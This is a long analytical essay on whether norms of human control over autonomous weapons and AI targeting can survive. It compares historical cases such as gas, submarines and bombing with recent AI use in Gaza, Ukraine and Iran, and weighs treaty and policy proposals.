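Delegates said little about the fighting in public. None of the fifteen who gave their views on the draft on 3 September 2026 mentioned Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, but the chair had asked them to be brief and keep to the text. At the November conference Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons. It also cited its 2024 paper, in which it said that the group must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Neither argument depends on a particular battle. Campaigners cited the fighting more readily, as a reason for a treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop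 Killer Robots, said after the conference that armies were already deploying the technology and that delay put civilians at risk.

Delegates may have cited the wars in the closed meetings where they settled the wording. But opponents did not need to persuade anyone that the fighting had made a rule impossible, because decisions required consensus and they could reject the word "negotiate".

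## When early use ended a norm and when it did not

The wars in which armies first used AI are still going on or only just over, so it is too early to know how they affected the norm of human control. The effects of older weapons are clearer. ICRC's *Arms control over emerging technologies* (2019) describes a parallel that Peter W. Singer, who writes about the future of war, draws between "killer robots" and the submarines of the First World War. He takes it as a reason to "be realistic" about legal and ethical standards in a war fought with new technology. But the same countries also used poison gas in that war, and they later treated gas very differently from submarines.

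### The cases side by side

"Copied" in the table covers enemies who answered in kind and other states that took up the practice later.

| Case | Agreed text before first use? | Clear line? | Breach visible? | Who condemned it? | Who copied it? | Anyone punished? | What became of the norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarines against merchant ships | Custom for surface ships; a treaty before the Second World War | Precise procedure, but "merchant ship" undefined | Sinkings yes, the American order of 1941 no | Neutrals in 1915–17; the Nyon states in 1937 | Britain and the United States | Dönitz convicted, but not sentenced for it | Text in force, full of exceptions |
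| Bombing of cities | Balloon ban, which had lapsed or which major powers had not joined | No | Raids yes, British aims no | The League; Roosevelt | Both sides | No | Detailed treaty in 1977 |
| Poison gas | Ban on gas shells, 1899 | Yes, with a loophole for cylinders | Yes | Britain; hardly any neutral | All the main armies in the west | No | Stronger bans in 1925 and 1997 |
| Nuclear weapons | None | Yes | Within a day | Writers, campaigners, diplomats at the UN | Nobody has used them since | No | Lasting norm of non-use |
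| Automated air defence | None | No | Only after accidents | Critics of the accidents, seldom of the automation | Many states | At most a recommended reprimand | A few seconds to veto tacitly accepted against missiles |
| AI-selected targets in Gaza | None on targeting software | No | Through leaks and interviews | UN officials and experts | Little evidence outside Israel | No | Professed; practice disputed |
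| Autonomous drones in Ukraine | Non-binding principles, 2019 | Definition disputed | One test secret for about two years; one strike traced from wreckage | Analysts, campaigners, a Ukrainian commander | Russia used them repeatedly; Ukraine is running trials | No | Undecided |
| AI targeting in the Iran war | Voluntary declaration, 2023 | No | Use announced; role in the Minab strike still secret | A UN mission and others, over the school | Too early to tell | No | Professed but undefined |

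Punishment cannot explain why the outcomes differ, because no court sentenced anyone for the early use of any of these weapons. The peace treaties of 1919 forbade Germany to have either gas or submarines, so they do not explain why those two cases differ. Copying by other armies does not explain the outcomes well either, since all the main armies on the Western Front copied the German gas attack and the ban was still restored in a stronger form. Having a written rule beforehand also made little difference. Germany broke both the ban on gas and the old rules on merchant ships in 1915, while the norm against nuclear use developed without a written rule.

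A government's excuses for breaking a norm are a weaker guide to whether the norm will survive than the *Nicaragua* judgment might suggest. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, writing on the blog Duck of Minerva, discusses Ryder McKeown's argument that a government harms a norm more by claiming that it no longer applies than by breaking it and denying the breach. If he is right, campaigners who press a government to state its policy may provoke the open claim they fear. Carpenter is not sure McKeown has shown this and asks for more cases. The history of older weapons gives his argument little support. Germany defended its gas attacks, its submarine campaign and its raids on London as reprisals, and Britain defended its own actions the same way. The excuses were nearly identical, but the three cases had different outcomes. An excuse may preserve a rule in law without making anyone more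 likely to obey it.

The explanation that best fits the cases is a clear line, which the norms against gas and nuclear weapons had and the others lacked. A detailed text does not guarantee a clear line. The London Protocol, for example, was more detailed than the Geneva Protocol but left more to a commander's judgment.

### Legro's test

Legro designed his measure of robustness to predict which rules states would keep in the Second World War. He ranked the submarine rules strongest, the ban on gas second and the limits on bombing weakest. The submarine rules prescribed a procedure and grew out of old custom, and every major navy had accepted them. The gas ban was simple, but the United States and Japan had not ratified it, and Italy had recently broken it in Ethiopia. No treaty on bombing was in force among the main belligerents.

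Stronger norms did not reliably last longer. The submarine rules were the strongest, but Germany dropped them in about six weeks, while the weaker gas ban held throughout the war. Each of Legro's eight cases covers one country's conduct with one of the three weapons. Norm strength correctly predicted 3.5 of the eight outcomes, counting a partial match as a half, while coin tosses would get four right on average.

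Legro's rival explanation, military culture, correctly predicted seven of the eight cases. By culture he means a service's settled beliefs about how to fight and which weapons suit it, such as the German navy's faith in submarine war against trade. Coin flips would match seven or more of the eight cases only about once in 28 tries. That comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the theory, because the cases are not independent (one side's restraint over gas depended on the other's) and Legro developed his argument by studying the same war.

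The culture theory does not predict the American submarine campaign. Before the war, the US Navy trained its submarines mainly to support the battle fleet and attack warships, so the theory predicts restraint, yet the navy ordered unrestricted warfare on the first day. The Diplomat's *Adapting to Change* (2013) praises the navy for improvising a new strategy almost instantly. If Talbott is right that planners had settled on economic warfare earlier, the navy improvised less, and its real beliefs had moved away from its official doctrine. That would partly save the theory, but it would also show how hard it is for an outsider to judge a service's culture before a war starts.

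Legro's result is evidence against the idea that stronger norms survive, at least as he measured strength. It leaves open whether strong norms recover better after a war, but his ranking predicts that poorly too. The submarine rules, the strongest of the three in 1939, now have the least practical effect. The limits on bombing were the weakest, yet they were set out in a detailed treaty in 1977, after governments had hardly discussed them for three decades. *How Norms Die*, an essay on torture and assassination in American policy, observes that a norm reported dead may only be latent and can revive.

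James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, accepts much of Legro's argument but adds that law shapes how military practices arise and how they play out in war (Morrow (2014), in *Assessing Variation across Issues*). Armies that regarded gas as a nuisance in the 1930s had spent more than a decade under a treaty that gave them little reason to build their plans around it.

### Can a norm die?

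Scholars disagree about what happened to the norm against unrestricted submarine warfare. In *Why Some Norms Disappear?*, Panke and Petersohn (2012) treated it as dead or dying. Their later article, *Norm challenges and norm death* (2016), uses six case studies to work out when norms die.

Panke and Petersohn find that a norm is seriously threatened only if its challengers are stronger than its defenders. The outcome then depends on how precise the norm is and whether the conditions around it are stable. If the norm is vague and conditions are stable, the challengers reinterpret it more narrowly, and it survives in that form. If it is precise and conditions are changing, states can't reinterpret the wording to fit, so they abandon it. Panke and Petersohn also find that states tend to challenge a norm by breaking it when no negotiating body oversees it, and by bargaining over it when one does.

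The submarine rules meet every condition for a norm to die. By the end of 1941 Germany, Britain and the United States had all dropped them, leaving no major navy to defend them. Their text was precise, but radio, aircraft, convoys and armed merchant ships had changed the war at sea. Legro argues that specificity makes a norm stronger. In Panke and Petersohn's account it can also make a norm brittle, which would help explain why the rule Legro ranked highest broke so fast.

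Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, argue that scholars who declare norms dead or dying make two mistakes. These scholars treat a norm as isolated, when it belongs to a larger structure of norms that helps it recover, and they measure its health by how well states comply. Percy and Sandholtz re-examine four norms that had been written off in this way, on mercenaries, unrestricted submarine warfare, torture and formal declarations of war. They conclude that states modified or replaced these norms, or that the norms became obsolete as circumstances changed. In their view, a norm dies only when the whole area of life it governed disappears.

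The later history of the submarine rules is evidence both that the norm survived and that it weakened. No party has renounced the London Protocol, a court convicted Dönitz of breaking it, and the ban on killing survivors in the water survived the war better than the duty to warn. A larger structure seems to support the norm. But later American manuals allow so many exceptions to the warning rule that it now protects very few ships.

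Percy and Sandholtz define dying as ceasing "to exist in any form", which makes their claim that norms rarely die partly true by definition. It is more useful to ask whether a surviving norm still forbids what it was written to forbid. The submarine rules largely do not. The rules on bombing have held up better, because the 1977 Protocol prohibits both terror bombing and area bombing, though many of the same states had practised them in the 1940s.

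*International Norm Disputes* compares four modern norms, including the torture ban and the moratorium on commercial whaling, with the historical cases of privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. It finds that a norm tends to weaken when challengers dispute the validity of its core claims. Kranzbühler came close to doing this at Nuremberg, when he argued that states first use new methods as reprisals and later accept them as legitimate. Hardly anyone has made a comparable argument for gas since Kohler in 1918.

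### When a breach makes a norm clearer

A violation can also leave a norm stronger. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) traces how this happened with the norm against torture. Lesch argues that an act becomes a violation only when someone with standing applies the norm to it and calls it a violation. Courts, tribunals and expert committees establish the facts and decide whether the act broke the norm, and their reasoning then passes into later treaties and official guidance.

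In the 1960s and 1970s the European human rights bodies found that Greece and the United Kingdom had violated the ban on torture and ill-treatment. Their findings produced a definition of torture, somewhat ambiguous about how severe the treatment had to be, that became part of the UN Convention against Torture in 1984. The committee that oversees the convention later found that Israel and the United States had breached it when interrogating terrorism suspects. In 2008 it issued a general comment confirming that the ban allows no exceptions. Lesch concludes that these bodies influenced the norm more than the powerful states that contested it.

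The wartime cases show why a formal finding matters. No court ruled on the bombing of cities after the Second World War, and governments did not define a lawful target in a treaty until 1977. The Nuremberg tribunal did find that Dönitz had broken the submarine rules. That finding remains one of the main reasons to think the rules survived in law, but it was a poor warning because it carried no penalty.

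Lesch thinks such determinations would help develop rules on autonomous weapons, since nobody has settled which practices break the existing ones. But his evidence comes from a treaty-backed ban that nearly every government accepted, and the bodies he studied had a mandate to judge. No court has a text on human control to apply. A judge could still rule on the Minab strike or the Zaporizhzhia petrol station under the law protecting civilians. The judge might then have to ask what checks the attackers had made, which would require access to the military's records.

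### Usefulness and timing

M. W. Royse argued in his 1928 book *Aerial Bombardment and the International Regulation of Warfare* that the more effective a weapon is, the less likely states are to restrict it. Submarines fit his rule, since they nearly starved Britain in 1917. Bombers fit it in 1939, and even the 1977 treaty may fit it, because by then the main air forces were acquiring guided bombs and had less need to burn whole districts.

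Gas fits Royse's theory less well than it seems to. Most generals thought it inferior to high explosive, but it could probably have delayed the Normandy landings, and Marshall thought it would work in the Pacific. Leaders still did not use it. Nuclear weapons fit the theory only in part. The states that have them have never accepted a ban, as Royse would expect, but none has used them in war since 1945, even though they are the most destructive weapons ever built. His rule predicts fairly well which bans governments will sign, but it is less reliable about which weapons they will use.

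The theory also needs a measure of effectiveness that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise anyone can call a weapon ineffective because armies gave it up. The best evidence is how officers judged the weapon before that decision, but Legro would point out that their judgments partly reflect habit.

Sawers blames timing instead, and finds that rules written before a weapon's first use are too vague to restrain it. The few rules in the table that predate first use did fail, but seldom because they were vague. The balloon declaration was clear but lasted only five years. The declaration on gas shells was, if anything, too narrow, because it named projectiles and Germany used cylinders. The rules for merchant ships were precise but suited cruisers better than submarines. These cases better support a more general finding, that people who write rules before seeing a weapon at work guess wrong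 about how armies will use it, and the rules may then be too vague, too narrow or too short-lived.

Rules written after first use did not always hold either. Governments had plenty of experience to draw on when they wrote the Geneva Protocol and the London Protocol after the First World War, but only the Geneva Protocol held between the main powers. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a counterexample in the other direction, since it is specific and predates the general use of such weapons. Armies may have found blinding lasers easy to give up, though, in which case the example supports Royse.

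### Nine hundred and forty-seven cases

Eight rows are too few to test any of these theories properly. The largest alternative is Morrow's dataset on how states behaved in wars between countries, from the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to the Gulf War of 1991. Draft chapters of his book, in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), explain how he built it. Each case is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one subject, such as Germany's treatment of British prisoners. He scored violations by severity and frequency and sorted the results into four levels.

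States often broke the laws of war, but in most cases they complied fully or nearly so. Of the 947 cases with real evidence, 41 per cent showed full compliance, 32 per cent high compliance, 21 per cent low compliance and 6 per cent little or no compliance.

In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, Morrow (2007) found that the subject of a rule affected compliance more than any other factor he tested. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons, followed by ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners and civilians. It was about one full level lower at the bottom of that list than at the top. Morrow explains the order by how easily individuals can commit violations on their own. A soldier cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it, but anyone with a rifle can shoot a prisoner. Unauthorised violations also confuse the enemy, who cannot tell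 a lapse in discipline from a change in policy and may retaliate either way.

Conduct at sea and bombing rank third and fourth out of eight for compliance, which is surprising because both look like great failures of the twentieth century. They probably look that way because the best-known cases come from the two world wars. Morrow finds that compliance falls as wars grow deadlier, and most wars in his data were much smaller than those two. Studying only the submarine campaigns and the burning of Hamburg would therefore make the laws of war seem weaker than they usually are.

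Morrow also tested whether formal agreement matters. In his model, a law of war works when each side expects the other to keep it and would rather both kept it than both abandoned it. A treaty that both have ratified creates the shared expectation but cannot create the preference. States whose enemy had also ratified the treaty answered violations in kind 28 to 162 per cent more reliably, depending on the comparison, and complied somewhat better overall. This fits the gas ban of 1939 to 1945, which worked as a mutual promise between countries able to retaliate. These results suggest that agreement between the two countries fighting matters more than many ratifications elsewhere.

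*Gaming the Laws of War*, Chilton's review of Morrow's finished book, repeats Morrow's clearest illustration. Germany and its western enemies had ratified the same treaty on prisoners, and about 4 per cent of the western soldiers Germany captured died in its camps. Germany shared no such treaty with the Soviet Union, and 57 per cent of captured Soviet soldiers died. This contrast is poor evidence about the effect of treaties, because the Nazi leadership regarded the war in the east as a war of annihilation and is unlikely to have fed Soviet prisoners because of a treaty.

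Morrow found that whether a violation was legally clear or disputed made almost no difference to how strongly the enemy responded. This is weak evidence against specificity, Legro's first criterion, because there were only ten disputed violations to compare when both sides had ratified the treaty. The finding matches the submarine case, where a carefully worded text did not save the rule.

Chilton questions how widely the results will apply. The theory grew out of the world wars, when ratifying a treaty helped show the enemy whether a state intended to comply. Nearly every state has now ratified the Geneva Conventions, so ratification no longer distinguishes states that intend to comply from those that don't, and wars within countries have become more common than wars between them. The wars in Ukraine and Iran are closer to those Morrow studied than the war in Gaza, which is not a conventional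 war between two states.

### Scoring human control

On Legro's three criteria, the norm of human control comes out weak.

Its specificity is low because the phrase most governments endorsed in 2025, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", largely leaves the standard to the army using the weapon. A narrower norm, that no weapon may attack people unless a person has chosen the target, would score better, perhaps medium, because a commander can usually tell whether an attack breaks it. But it would not cover Lavender or Maven, since a person approves their targets.

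The norm of human control also has low durability. It has been under discussion for only about thirteen years, and air defence practice had already lowered the standard before the talks began. Since then, the reported 20-second checks in Gaza, the test near Bakhmut and the strike on Zaporizhzhia have all strained it. The best evidence that the norm can last is Ukraine's reported rule that a person must verify the target in the final stage. A country fighting for survival gives up some military advantage by keeping such a rule, though the trials in Crimea weaken that evidence.

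Concordance is medium at most. By November 2026 most CCW parties were at least open to negotiating a binding instrument. Even governments that resist one tend to say they accept the principle, as American, Israeli and Russian officials have all done, but they disagree about whether the law requires it. Several of the states whose weapons matter most refuse to be bound.

That profile is closest to the limits on bombing in 1939, when governments agreed that nobody should attack civilians as such but had settled very little about what that meant in practice. Legro's ranking would predict early and widespread breaches, but it did no better than chance in his own test, so the prediction deserves little weight. Military culture may be a better guide. Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, written before the Iran war, pushed commanders to adopt AI faster, and the head of Israel's Unit 8200 had described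 people as a bottleneck. By contrast, the Ukrainian officers whom CSIS interviewed wanted people to keep making the decision to attack. This suggests that the American and Israeli armed forces are more likely to loosen control than Ukraine's. But the Ukrainian officers were discussing a future war plan, and their view may change when Russian jamming next improves.

Panke and Petersohn's conditions do not clearly predict whether the norm of human control will be reinterpreted or abandoned. The norm is vague, which favours reinterpretation, but the technology is changing very fast, which favours abandonment, and their two main outcomes do not exactly cover this combination. So far the evidence suggests reinterpretation. No major government has said that machines should decide whom to kill, so challengers have not disputed the core claim and have argued instead over what counts as control. One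 exception is the Lieber Institute post that declared human approval of every attack effectively dead, though its remedy still holds commanders responsible.

Morrow's results suggest a further weakness in norms that rely on human approval of targets. Commanders control whether a drone has an autonomous mode through the software they issue, much as they controlled the use of gas. But how carefully a name is checked depends on the individual officer, as the treatment of prisoners depends on each guard, and thousands of officers may be checking names at once. The enemy also cannot see a hurried approval, so it cannot respond with the kind of retaliation that enforced the gas ban.

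### Few cases, chosen for how they ended

The comparisons in the table are weaker than they look. Gas and nuclear weapons are famous because armies stopped using them, and submarines and bombing because the restraints on them failed badly. Weapons that armies dropped quietly or adopted without argument seldom appear in such lists. A researcher who followed every new weapon since 1850 from its introduction might find that early use had no consistent effect.

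The table also has six possible explanations but only four finished cases, the older weapons. Two of their norms failed in the next war and two held. If each explanatory column were filled in with yes or no by coin toss, the chance that at least one would match the outcomes perfectly, in one direction or the other, would be about 55 per cent. The clear line's match with the outcomes could be a coincidence of this kind, although Schelling's reasoning gives the clear line some support from outside these cases.

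The cases are also not independent, because the same governments fought in both world wars and used their experience with one weapon to decide how to treat another. Britain armed its merchant ships in 1939 because of Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, and Churchill argued for using gas by pointing to the bombing of cities.

Judgments of a norm's strength also vary widely with the measure used, which has often led to competing conclusions, according to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann 2025). Morrow's large sample of 947 cases avoids the problem of choosing famous ones, but it counts compliance, and Percy and Sandholtz deny that compliance shows how strong a norm is.

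The hardest problem is telling whether a state broke a norm because others already had or because the weapon was useful. When the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare in 1941, it had Germany's example, but it also had long-range submarines and an island enemy that depended on imports. It would have had the same military reason to sink Japanese tankers if Germany had obeyed every rule in the Atlantic. The same doubt applies to Ukraine's trials in Crimea, which would make sense against Russian jamming whether or not a drone had hit Zaporizhzhia. To show that precedent caused a decision, historians would need a case in which officials cited an earlier breach in private, when they had no audience to persuade, and chose a weapon they had previously thought useful but forbidden. The nearest example is the American army's staff paper of June 1945, which predicted that future enemies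 would use gas anyway, but its proposal was not adopted.

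## What this implies for rules on human control

The norm of human control lacks the clear line that the norms against gas and nuclear weapons had. Negotiators could draw one at letting a weapon choose which people to kill, the practice that governments seem least willing to defend.

### A ban on weapons that choose people

*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog on 3 December 2026, called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC had already set out its reasoning in a position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Sensors trigger an autonomous weapon when something matches a "target profile", such as the shape or heat of a type of vehicle. The user does not know exactly what will trigger it, or when and where, so has to judge before launch that every possible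 strike would be lawful.

A commander can do that for a warship, which stays a military target all day, but a person's legal status can change within seconds. Soldiers who surrender or collapse from their wounds gain protection at once, and civilians lose theirs only while they take part in the fighting. A sensor may not distinguish a man laying down his rifle from one about to raise it. Governments also interpret some signals differently. The paper lists the United States and Canada among those that take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, and Belgium and France among those that take it as surrender.

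A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would restrict armies less than it might seem, since states could keep Phalanx and the radar-hunting Harpy. Stop Killer Robots' *Advisory Note on Autonomous Weapon Systems that Target Humans* (2022) cites the 1997 landmine treaty as a precedent, because it forbids mines that a person sets off but allows anti-vehicle mines. The Bakhmut test would violate the ban, and other governments could cite the ban when the next such test came to light.

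*Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, supports such a ban but stresses that it would not be enough. One gap is that an army could program a drone to look for motorcycles instead of soldiers and kill many of the same men. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia was reportedly looking for propane tanks, so a ban limited to weapons that target people might not have covered it. The ban would not cover Lavender or Maven either.

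Cheating would also be easy, since an army can make a piloted drone autonomous by changing its software. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco points out that algorithms leave few physical traces, unlike chemical stockpiles, which inspectors could count and destroy.

The ICRC thinks weapons bans work best before armies have the weapon, and cites the 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers. Those bans succeeded, but the 1899 bans on bombing from balloons and on gas shells also came early, and they failed. The same 1899 conference banned bullets that expand in the body, and Trabucco writes that many colonial powers said this ban applied only to wars among European nations. The chance to act early on autonomous weapons has also partly passed. Human Rights Watch (2016) urged a ban before these weapons entered arsenals.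 The ICRC's paper, first published in October 2025, said armies were using them against objects, not people. The public account of the Bakhmut test appeared eight months later.

Even so, this is the only proposal for AI weapons that draws a line nearly as simple as "no gas". Its weakness is that much of the killing done with AI falls outside it.

### A treaty without the major powers

The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November review conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Supporters of such rules could negotiate them outside the CCW, without Russia and the United States if necessary, as Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic proposed in 2022. Canada did this for landmines after the CCW adopted rules in 1996 that most governments thought too weak. Norway did the same for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over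 a wide area, and those negotiations produced a treaty in 2008.

Both treaties have more than 100 parties. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, and the ICRC credits it with greatly reducing the number of victims. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would also have some legal effect on states that stayed out, because a customary rule allowing such weapons would be very unlikely to form if a hundred governments had formally rejected them.

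The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have not joined the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia has mined Ukraine on a vast scale, and both Russian and Ukrainian forces have fired cluster munitions. The United States has sent Ukraine both types of weapon.

In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to withdraw from the cluster munitions treaty. Five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, left the landmine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine said in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations under the landmine treaty, although the treaty does not let a country leave during a war. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in.

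The five states that left the landmine treaty followed its withdrawal rules, acknowledging that it bound them, and most members remain. But none of the five was at war. They gave up a norm that had been consolidated for over two decades because they feared an enemy outside the treaty. Drones matter more than mines to the defence of Ukraine, so a drone treaty without Russia would probably lose the same members sooner, or never gain them. Finland announced its departure from the landmine treaty in July 2025 and two months later joined the states ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons in the CCW. That is consistent with wanting a rule that also binds Russia, though Finland may simply see the two kinds of weapon differently.

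### Limits that someone can measure

The ICRC wants limits on the autonomous weapons that a ban would leave lawful. It says these weapons should attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. It also wants a treaty to limit how long they operate, how large an area they cover, and how many attacks they make.

Area and time matter because a weapon makes more mistakes the more objects it examines. Suppose a drone wrongly identifies one civilian vehicle in 200 as a tank. If it searches a one-kilometre radius containing 20 civilian vehicles, the chance that it mistakes at least one of them is about 10 per cent. Tripling the radius makes the area nine times as large. With 180 vehicles, the chance rises to about 59 per cent, although the software's error rate is the same. A longer search has a similar effect if traffic keeps passing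 through.

Older treaties set numerical limits of this kind. A 1907 convention required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control, though it did little to restrain mining in either world war. The cluster munitions treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one is designed to attack a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. An army can gradually stretch the meaning of "context-appropriate human control" without anyone noticing, but it would be harder to hide a change from 30 minutes to three hours.

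The ICRC also asks that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off where feasible. Otherwise, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. A drone whose control link was jammed could therefore still attack a tank. This makes the rule much easier for Ukraine to accept, but also easier for others to abuse, since each army would decide for itself what was feasible.

A minimum time for each review is an obvious rule for software that recommends targets, but a required step can achieve little. A five-minute minimum would have made the reported 20-second checks in Gaza a plain violation. However, Emery (2020) describes a required step that had little effect in *Historical and Contemporary Reflections on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American military used a program nicknamed Bugsplat to estimate civilian deaths. It predicted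 more than 30 deaths in each of 22 of the 30 planned raids. General Tommy Franks replied, "Go ahead, we're doing all 30." In Emery's view, the estimate let commanders meet the requirement to take care as a formality.

A minimum review time could also become a formality. An army could keep up its pace by adding reviewers, and no single minimum would suit both an incoming missile and a family home. In Minab, a requirement to check each building against one source outside the targeting system would have helped more than a longer review.

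### Investigating strikes in public

Much of what outsiders know about AI in these wars comes from leaks, interviews and wreckage. If governments had to explain publicly what happened when a strike went wrong, other states could no longer cite ignorance as a reason for staying silent. The Pentagon has done this before, releasing an unclassified version of its investigators' report within seven weeks of the *Vincennes* shooting down the Iranian airliner. Nearly nine months after the strike on Minab, it had released nothing comparable.

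Members of Congress want this for Minab, and the response to chemical weapons offers a model for the formal rulings that Lesch favours. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN inquiry into gas attacks in Syria. The next year, the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted to let the convention's own organisation name the attackers, and it has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. But that organisation had a treaty that defined the offence, and no such treaty exists for human control.

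Armies also have a legitimate reason for secrecy. A report that a drone's software confuses one kind of vehicle with another would show the enemy how to fool it. Investigators could withhold such details, as they did in 1988, and still publish who approved the target, how long the approval took and what evidence the reviewer saw. A government could refuse to publish even that, and outsiders would then have only the wreckage to examine.

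The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The channel might keep a malfunction from starting a war, but nobody else will learn what happened unless the two governments publish what passes through it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

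On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the point.

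The statement was a political promise with no way to verify it, so whether it still stands depends on what the two governments now say. The evidence since then is mixed. In 2025 the Trump administration voted against the General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. In September 2026 Xi pressed for AI safeguards at a White House summit while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

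The two presidents met again in Shenzhen that November, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He counted this among the main achievements of the trip (The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). An agreement on all military decisions would include nuclear ones, so the 2024 promise appears to survive in substance.

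The wording of the Trump-Xi understanding may have become weaker as its scope grew. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name was "involved" in the decision, but it is harder to say that he controlled it. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Bessent spoke on 20 November, the same day that, according to Løvold, Russia and the United States were in Geneva blocking a mandate for legal rules.

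A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is useful because a state that automated them would be openly breaking its word. The promise is also easy to make, since no president wants to hand over that decision. But it would not stop software from shaping what a president sees in the few minutes after a warning of an attack.

### The case against new rules

Opponents of a treaty can cite the ICRC's own view that existing law applies to any technology and already prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot direct or limit. Attacking a civilian petrol station, for example, is illegal whether or not a person steers the drone. The ICRC also says that a rigorous legal review before an army adopts a weapon should impose many of the limits the ICRC wants. Opponents can add that states could read a list of forbidden machines as allowing anything it omits, as German lawyers argued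 in 1915 about gas released from cylinders. The governments most likely to obey a new treaty are probably those that already obey the old ones, so it might restrain only the more careful side.

The weak point in this argument is that governments disagree about what existing law requires, including whether it requires human control at all. Brazil, Chile and Mexico told the Geneva talks in 2021 that there was "a clear need" for specific rules, according to the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2023). Each state also reviews its own weapons.

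A more serious objection is that an early ban could lead to more civilian deaths. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that a machine would not seek revenge and need not fear for its own survival, so where a frightened soldier would shoot, it could wait until it was sure of its target. One of the officers who used Lavender defended it on similar grounds. If software one day recognises surrender better than people do, a ban on weapons that select human targets would keep the less reliable method in use.

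William Crozier made much the same case as Arkin when he opposed a permanent balloon ban in 1899, and he was partly right. Guided bombs did arrive, but only after the bombing of Hamburg and Tokyo. So far armies have mostly used AI to strike faster. A treaty could allow for Arkin's hope by requiring parties to review the ban every ten years, but a ban that lapsed unless they renewed it could end like the balloon declaration.

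Opponents can also say that law improves with experience. Emery would prefer a ban in advance but thinks too many key states lack the will. He calls the fear that nobody could rein in killer robots overinflated, and points out that states have often used a weapon first and restrained it later. Gas and landmines fit this pattern. His main example, submarines, is weaker, because he describes them as far more restrained after two world wars but overlooks the exceptions in later American manuals.

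Waiting for experience is also risky, because it makes sense only if a rule will still be possible afterward. Trabucco observes that efforts to ban a weapon usually collapse once it has become central to military power. This risk is easy to miss in the gas case because generals had never come to depend on gas and could give it up. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's work on the law of warfare, told Gault (2026), in *AI Is Already 'Amplifying the Destruction' of War*, that AI is already speeding up both the choice of targets and the attacks on them.

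### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that "human control" is the wrong standard because it assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage them closely, and because it limits what armies can do with more capable systems. They propose an alternative based on "mission command", which many Western armies use with their own troops. A commander states the purpose of an operation, the outcome wanted and the acceptable risks, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve that outcome. They cite Australian doctrine, which treats command as a matter of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and control as the narrower matter of carrying out orders.

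A rule about what the commander decides before launch could still work where the enemy can jam the link to a drone. A rule that requires a pilot for every drone may fail there, much as the rules on attacking merchant ships failed for submarines.

The comparison between drones and troops fails because a commander trusts a lieutenant who can ask what an order means, refuse an unlawful one and stand trial afterwards, and a drone can do none of these. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

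The standard might also have permitted the Bakhmut test, in which soldiers chose an area and a purpose and left the rest to the drones. Adopting "command" without strict limits on area, time and targets would turn current practice into the rule and so entrench the precedent. With the ICRC's limits, it would differ from human control mainly in name.

### What the public would accept

Public horror helped keep gas out of ordinary use, so it matters whether people feel a similar horror about AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not. Within each group, the AI's role ranged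 from giving advice to acting alone.

People in every country surveyed preferred the non-lethal uses and gave their lowest ratings to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Even so, its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. An attacking drone might have scored lower than this defensive system.

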